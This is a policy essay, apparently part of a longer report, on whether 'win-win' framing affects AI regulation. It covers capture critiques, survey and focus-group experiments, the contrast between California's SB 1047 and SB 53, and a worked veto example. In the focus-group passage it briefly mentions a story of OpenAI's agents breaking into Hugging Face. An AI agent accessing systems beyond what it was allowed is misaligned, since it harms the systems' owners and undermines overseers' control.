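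An opt-in system would shift the burden to AI companies, but they would have to find millions of owners, including some who cannot be traced, and a small developer might manage this less well than Google. A public list of training sources would be a cheaper improvement, since creators could at least find out whether their work had been used. California's training data law partly does this by requiring summaries. The June draft would have overridden that law, so creators stood to lose from the preemption bargain even though it had little to do with copyright.

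### Subscribers who sued over a slowdown

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development.

The claim is unproven, and a chief executive can call for a slowdown without making an agreement with a rival. But subscribers could lose from a real agreement. If it delayed a better model by six months, a subscriber who valued the improvement at $5 a month would lose $30 worth of value. The subscriber might still gain overall, since a slower race could make a serious accident less likely. Subscribers who care little about that risk, or think it is imaginary, would see the delay only as a loss.

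The lawsuit also shows a legal risk in safety agreements between companies. In Bova and colleagues' race model, no company gains by taking more care alone, so the companies need to act together. But competition law can prohibit rivals from agreeing to offer customers less. A law requiring the same precautions from every company would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would not need to agree with each other. It would also give subscribers a chance to object through their representatives before it passed.

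### Regulatory capture and expertise

Regulatory capture happens when a government body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. People usually picture lobbyists weakening a rule, which does happen. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that California weakened its frontier AI law after lobbying by the technology industry.

Critics also say that companies can influence lawmakers less visibly, by shaping which harms lawmakers see as AI problems and therefore which people they see as affected. Gondwe finds this in Google's paper, which proposes a new regulator for frontier AI to deal with dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but says that existing laws can mostly handle chatbots and automated decisions. Existing laws do cover some harms from these systems, since fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses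 AI. But Gondwe replies that many harms from ordinary AI systems build up through small decisions that break no law. For example, a local newspaper may lose readers to AI summaries until it closes, even if no company has copied its articles.

Ericson and colleagues go further, arguing that most AI policy is based on the assumption that its purpose is to spread the benefits of AI while keeping the risks acceptable, and that this assumption already favours business. They want governments to "confront, rather than accommodate" capitalist interests. On this view, companies' support for a policy is a reason to be suspicious of it.

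Some evidence supports the milder version of this critique. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state AI bills had failed, while more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had become law. By August, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to ARI's policy framework (2026). Lawmakers who start from these blueprints may never consider the people the blueprints leave out.

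But modest bills may also pass because more legislators agree with them, or because nobody yet knows how to write a good strict one. Industry also loses sometimes, which would be hard to explain if capture were the only force in AI policy. Many companies wanted preemption in 2025, but only one senator voted to keep it. Public Knowledge persuaded the sponsors of the June draft to narrow their bill.

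The critique is more convincing about who gets to take part. In the FRONTIER Act's first week, Trahan's office quoted nine organisations in support of it. Most work on AI policy or safety, and none is a union or a group representing artists or electricity customers. Sponsors quote supporters, so the list is weak evidence by itself. But taking part requires staff who can read a long bill within seven weeks, and people who each stand to pay $250 a year more for electricity rarely fund such staff.

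Companies can reasonably reply that they know things nobody else does. Only a developer has seen how its unreleased models behave, and a regulator who doesn't understand the technology may write expensive, useless rules. Gondwe accepts much of this and says lawmakers shouldn't dismiss Google's proposal just because Google made it. The new regulator would pay competitive salaries to attract specialists, which could ease a real shortage.

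Still, this expertise covers only some of the decisions. An engineer at Google can say whether a certain kind of dangerous behaviour in a model can be detected, but has no special knowledge of how much risk the public should accept or whether a household should pay for a power line. Companies can supply technical evidence without also deciding which losses count.

The design of Google's proposed regulator makes this separation difficult. The industry would fund it and hold some of the seats on its board, and the regulator would have to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race". Gondwe suggests a majority of public-interest members, funding that companies must provide by law but don't administer, published summaries of audits, and limits on staff moving between the regulator and the companies. The auditors in the June draft would need similar protection, because their income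 would depend on the developers they audited. CAISI could revoke a lenient auditor's licence, but only if it had enough experts of its own to notice that the audits were lenient.

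## Does the win-win framing decide which proposals pass?

Companies that influence which harms lawmakers notice may also influence which remedies they consider. Calling good AI policy a win-win could help companies do this, because a proposal that costs developers a lot of money doesn't fit that description, even before anyone has weighed its benefits. The framing might also work in more innocent ways, by persuading people that a rule is worth having or by making it easier for companies and politicians to join a coalition behind it. Experiments can measure persuasion, but evidence about coalitions has to come from real bills. The framing's effect on which remedies lawmakers consider is the hardest to study because it concerns proposals that never get a vote.

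### Do people believe that both sides can win?

Economists usually assume that a voluntary purchase leaves both buyer and seller better off, since either could have refused. Many people disagree. In *Win–win denial*, Johnson, Zhang and Keil (2021) had participants read about simple exchanges and judge whether each party ended up better or worse off. Across four studies, and eight more in a supplement, participants consistently thought buyers were less likely to benefit than sellers.

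In the supplement to *Win–Win Denial*, 52.3% of participants thought both sides gained when a buyer paid a dealership $33,000 for a Toyota, while 39.5% thought the dealer won and the buyer lost. Even for a $15 haircut, only 60.5% thought both sides gained.

If two in five people think a car buyer loses, they may be at least as doubtful when a company and a government announce an agreement that is good for everyone. Calling the agreement a win-win could even backfire by making people wonder who really benefits. Both points are guesses, because the participants judged purchases, not policies. Policies also affect people who never agreed to them, so it may be more reasonable to doubt a win-win claim about an AI law than one about a purchase such as a haircut.

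### Messages about AI

No published experiment seems to have tested what difference the words "win-win" make to an AI bill. The closest test is *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some participants read a fictitious politician's statement about AI, automation and jobs, and others read nothing.

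The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers. A balanced statement said the future was uncertain and promised to do both. This is much like a win-win message, though it didn't claim that nobody would lose. The table shows how each statement changed people's answers, in percentage points, compared with reading no statement.

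| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear change |

Among people shown no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions. By comparison, the balanced message made people slightly more supportive of government action but slightly less willing to sign a petition. Among those still willing to sign one, it raised the share choosing the balanced petition by 6.1 points. A message that moves people towards the middle might therefore suit a politician better than a campaign that needs active supporters.

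These effects are small and probably don't last. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements no longer affected their policy preferences. The experiment was about jobs, and people may react differently to messages about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Another experiment made people choose between the two aims that a win-win policy is supposed to combine. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Participants compared pairs of invented proposals with three randomly varied features: whether they aimed at safety or innovation, put governments or companies in charge, and worked nationally or internationally. Participants chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, a gap about four times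 as large as that for either of the other two features. The United States had one of the strongest preferences for safety, but in China the preference was small enough to be due to chance.

This result suggests that sponsors may not need to promise the public a policy without trade-offs, but the design can't show whether people would prefer a proposal that promised both safety and innovation. Similarly, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that in an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered American voters, a majority preferred stricter regulation even when the question said the United States might lose its lead in AI as a result. However, accepting a loss of innovation is easy in a survey, and people might change their minds if they learned which products they would have to wait for.

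Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, university-level education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others. Legislators and their advisers tend to belong to this group, so the promise to protect innovation may matter more in a legislature than among voters.

Voters also seem to like some policies that are plainly bad for AI companies. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has warned against preemption. In one part, each participant heard about a candidate with a randomly assigned party and position on AI. Both Trump and Harris voters liked candidates more when they supported laws that make AI companies liable for harm to children. In another part, participants rated quotations without knowing who had said them.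 About 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment", while 35% agreed with the investor David Sacks about removing red tape to help American companies win. The quotations differed in too many ways to show why people preferred one to another, but praise for innovation wasn't the most popular message.

Concrete examples may persuade people better than any general framing. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to show their reactions to a script arguing for AI safety rules. The first script cited warnings about catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The second script replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, which most participants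 had not heard. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the effect as "sizable" but gives no figures. The firm also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the story may not explain the whole effect. A rival script that promised dramatic improvements in health, food production and the economy did badly because participants didn't believe it.

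### Reaching the people who decide

It also matters what gets legislators' attention, because they write the bills and voters don't. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to send about 7,300 American state legislators one of six emails about AI, chosen at random, inviting them to a webinar. A story, such as one about a wrongful arrest caused by facial recognition, raised engagement by 30% compared with basic information about the think tank (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*). Factual information about AI worked equally well. So did economic and ethical messages, among members of both parties.

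Campaigners therefore don't seem to need an economic argument just to get attention. But the experiment measured clicks on a fact sheet and webinar sign-ups rather than votes for a law, and it took place a year before ChatGPT came out.

One adviser, who briefs ministers' staff and senior civil servants in Europe, thinks arguments about framing miss the main problem, which is that most officials have never heard the case that AI is dangerous in any form. The adviser was replying to campaigners who were debating whether to state their fears about AI bluntly or more strategically. By the adviser's estimate, perhaps 2% of the policymakers they deal with know enough to have an opinion. Another 10% or so have heard something, mostly from people who dismiss the danger, and the remaining 88% have never discussed it.

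These figures are one person's impression of their own contacts, but the argument is plausible. If 88 officials in 100 haven't heard of a proposal, a better slogan that wins over a quarter of the other 12 gains three supporters. Explaining the proposal to half of the 88 and persuading only one in ten of them gains more than four. Consistent with this, Schiff and Schiff found that legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI laws were significantly more likely to respond to the emails. Framing still affects how many officials agree to a meeting and what they remember from it.

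### From SB 1047 to SB 53

On 29 September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill by state senator Scott Wiener. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The California Governor's Office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), said the new law would help the state "both boost innovation and protect public safety". These events don't show that the second bill succeeded because its supporters had found a win-win way to present it.

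The win-win framing probably did not decide the outcome, because Wiener had presented the first bill, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in much the same way. The governor's office also published its description of SB 53 after Newsom had decided to sign it. The two bills differed much more in content than in how they were presented.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
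|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Developers write one, publish a version and follow it | Large developers publish one and follow it |
| Release of dangerous models | Forbidden if the risk of catastrophic harm is unreasonable | No such rule |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to turn off models they control | No such rule |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

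The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, argued that SB 1047 mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. SB 53 kept that part but left out the requirements that could have cost a company most, such as holding back a finished model. For a model that cost $100 million in computing to train, the maximum penalties under SB 1047 would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited false statement or ignoring its own framework, according to a California Legislature analysis. A large developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the law firm ZwillGen, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of its annual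 revenue.

Companies' positions changed too. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Anthropic praised SB 53, and OpenAI and Meta acknowledged its good points without explicitly endorsing it. Labour and civil society groups also supported SB 53.

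A win-win framing may have helped hold this coalition together. Its members didn't have to agree about the danger, and Engagious similarly found that people supported its six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. But companies had a simpler reason to soften their opposition. An analysis by the California State Assembly (2025) shows that late amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also limited some kinds of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, and let developers keep their risk assessments of internally used models out of public view. An earlier Assembly analysis describes a requirement for outside auditors from 2030, which the final law doesn't contain. These changes would have reduced the bill's burden on companies regardless of how it was framed.

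Part of the industry still did not see SB 53 as a win. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that some of the biggest names in technology spent millions on a last-minute campaign against it. Newsom signed it anyway, so companies could not block every proposal they opposed.

### The governor's reasons

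In his veto message, Newsom (2024) said that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. He wanted evidence-based rules that could keep up with the technology, and he worried about curtailing innovation. But he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. Wiener replied that Newsom had criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

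Some of these objections also apply to SB 53. It concentrates on the most powerful models, puts its heaviest duties on the richest developers, and does not distinguish between a model that helps run a hospital and one used for low-risk tasks. Newsom could fairly say that this matters less when a law mainly requires companies to publish information, since that requirement does little harm even if the model turns out to be safe. In that case, SB 53's milder requirements still explain why he signed it.

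SB 53 better meets Newsom's demand for evidence and flexibility. On the day of the veto, he announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state develop AI rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that the resulting working group's June 2025 report called for transparency requirements and whistleblower protections. SB 53 includes both. The law also requires a state agency to recommend updates every year, according to a summary from the California Governor's Office. The working group's report may have convinced Newsom, or it may have given him political cover for a law he was already willing to sign.

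Events between the two decisions probably helped too. In 2024 Newsom had written that a California-only approach might be justified, especially if Congress didn't act. By September 2025 Congress had still passed no AI safety law, and the Senate had refused to stop states from passing their own. Several leading developers had also published safety frameworks under the Seoul commitments, so a duty to publish one would burden them less than it would have a year earlier.

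Two bills are too few to tell how much each of these changes contributed. The milder duties and the expert report seem more important than the framing, which hardly changed. Researchers could test this by describing each bill to randomly chosen groups of legislative staff, with and without the promise to boost innovation. If the promise raised support for SB 53 but not for SB 1047, it would be helping only bills that already cost companies little.

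### Proposals that never get a vote

In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that researchers miss some uses of power if they look only at who wins decisions. People can also use power to keep an issue from coming up for decision, which limits public debate to questions that are safe for them. In a passage quoted in a FutureLearn course, they wrote that people have power if they create or reinforce "barriers to the public airing of policy conflicts", even unconsciously. Baumgartner, in *Agenda Setting in Comparative Perspective*, credits them and E. E. Schattschneider with drawing political scientists' attention to the issues that stay off the agenda.

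The win-win framing could act as a barrier of this kind. If everyone at a meeting accepts that good AI policy doesn't burden innovators, nobody has to argue against a licensing law, because its supporters will know not to suggest it. Companies don't have to plan this. An official who sincerely wants a policy that everyone can support may leave out the expensive options to save time.

As an invented example, suppose there are four possible safety measures, and developers can veto any that costs them more than 1.

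| Measure | Cost to developers | Benefit to the public | Net gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | 0 | 1 | 1 | Passes |
| Reporting | 1 | 3 | 2 | Passes |
| Independent audits | 4 | 10 | 6 | Vetoed |
| Power to block releases | 8 | 15 | 7 | Vetoed |

The four measures would bring the public 29 units of benefit, but the public receives only 4 of those units. Every measure is a Kaldor–Hicks improvement, yet the veto blocks the two with the largest net gains.

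Someone who studied only the adopted measures would get a misleading picture. They would see 4 units of benefit for a cost of 1 and might conclude that AI safety is nearly free. In fact the veto has removed every measure that could have shown otherwise. Examples of successful win-win policies therefore can't show that the best policies are win-wins. (The cheap measures do give better value for each unit of cost: 4 units of benefit for every unit, compared with about 2 for the vetoed ones. That is a good reason to adopt them first, but the other two would still be worth adding.)

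The veto also gives developers a reason to exaggerate their costs. If they convince legislators that reporting would cost them 2 instead of 1, that measure also fails and the public gets only 1 of the 29 units.

The public could get around the veto by compensating the developers. If it paid them 3 to accept audits and 7 to accept the power to block releases, each measure would leave them only 1 worse off and all four would pass. The public would keep 19 units instead of 4. Governments could compensate them with tax credits or by overriding some state laws. Taxpayers may reasonably object to paying companies not to endanger them, and a company that expects payment has a reason to resist precautions it would otherwise take. But anyone who insists on win-win policies should at least consider compensation before giving up on the larger measures.

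In this example, the veto alone determines which measures pass, so the framing has no effect. The same two measures would pass if developers had no veto but legislators refused to consider anything that wasn't a win-win. Someone who knew only which measures passed couldn't tell these cases apart. They would also need to know whether anyone had proposed the other two.

Debnam made a similar criticism of Bachrach and Baratz in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), arguing that "nondecision" had not become a useful tool of analysis and that researchers could answer the questions it raised by studying decisions in the ordinary way. The California record partly supports this. SB 1047 passed the legislature before Newsom vetoed it, and earlier versions of SB 53 included audits and a higher penalty. Those were decisions, and anyone can look up what legislators removed. In Washington, senators' 2026 draft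 included a power to block models, so the win-win framing hadn't stopped them from proposing even that.

Proposals that legislators' staff never wrote down are harder to study. The European adviser's experience suggests that officials had simply never heard of some of these ideas. Interviews with staff could help distinguish those cases from ones where staff dropped an idea because they were sure companies would never accept it.

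### A small law or a large bill

Supporters of win-win policies can reply, with good reason, that a small measure that passes is better than a large one that fails. In the example, reporting brings the public 3, while a power to block releases brings it nothing if rejected. Winter and Bullock make a version of this argument when they say that sweeping proposals have poor prospects.

The reply assumes that the large measure would fail. If campaigners could pursue only one measure, and reporting was certain to pass, reporting would be the better choice unless the power to block releases had more than a 20% chance of passing (20% of 15 is 3) or audits had more than a 30% chance. Campaigners don't have to choose if they can pursue both a small and a large measure without hurting either, but the experiments on nudges and carbon taxes suggest that an easy measure can reduce support for a stronger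 one.

The reply also treats the developers' veto as fixed. If a serious accident or a good campaign raised the cost that developers could be made to accept from 1 to 4, audits would pass and add 10 units of benefit, more than twice what the two small measures provide together. Campaigners who spend all their time looking for policies that companies will accept may miss such a chance. But those who hold out for audits may wait years for an accident that never comes, while the public goes without even the small measures.

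Finally, a bill that fails may still achieve something. The veto of SB 1047 led to the expert group whose report helped bring about SB 53, and companies may have found the second bill easier to accept because they had seen the first. California might have passed a transparency law anyway, perhaps sooner if Wiener had started with one. But if SB 1047 did help, its supporters were right to propose it even though it failed.
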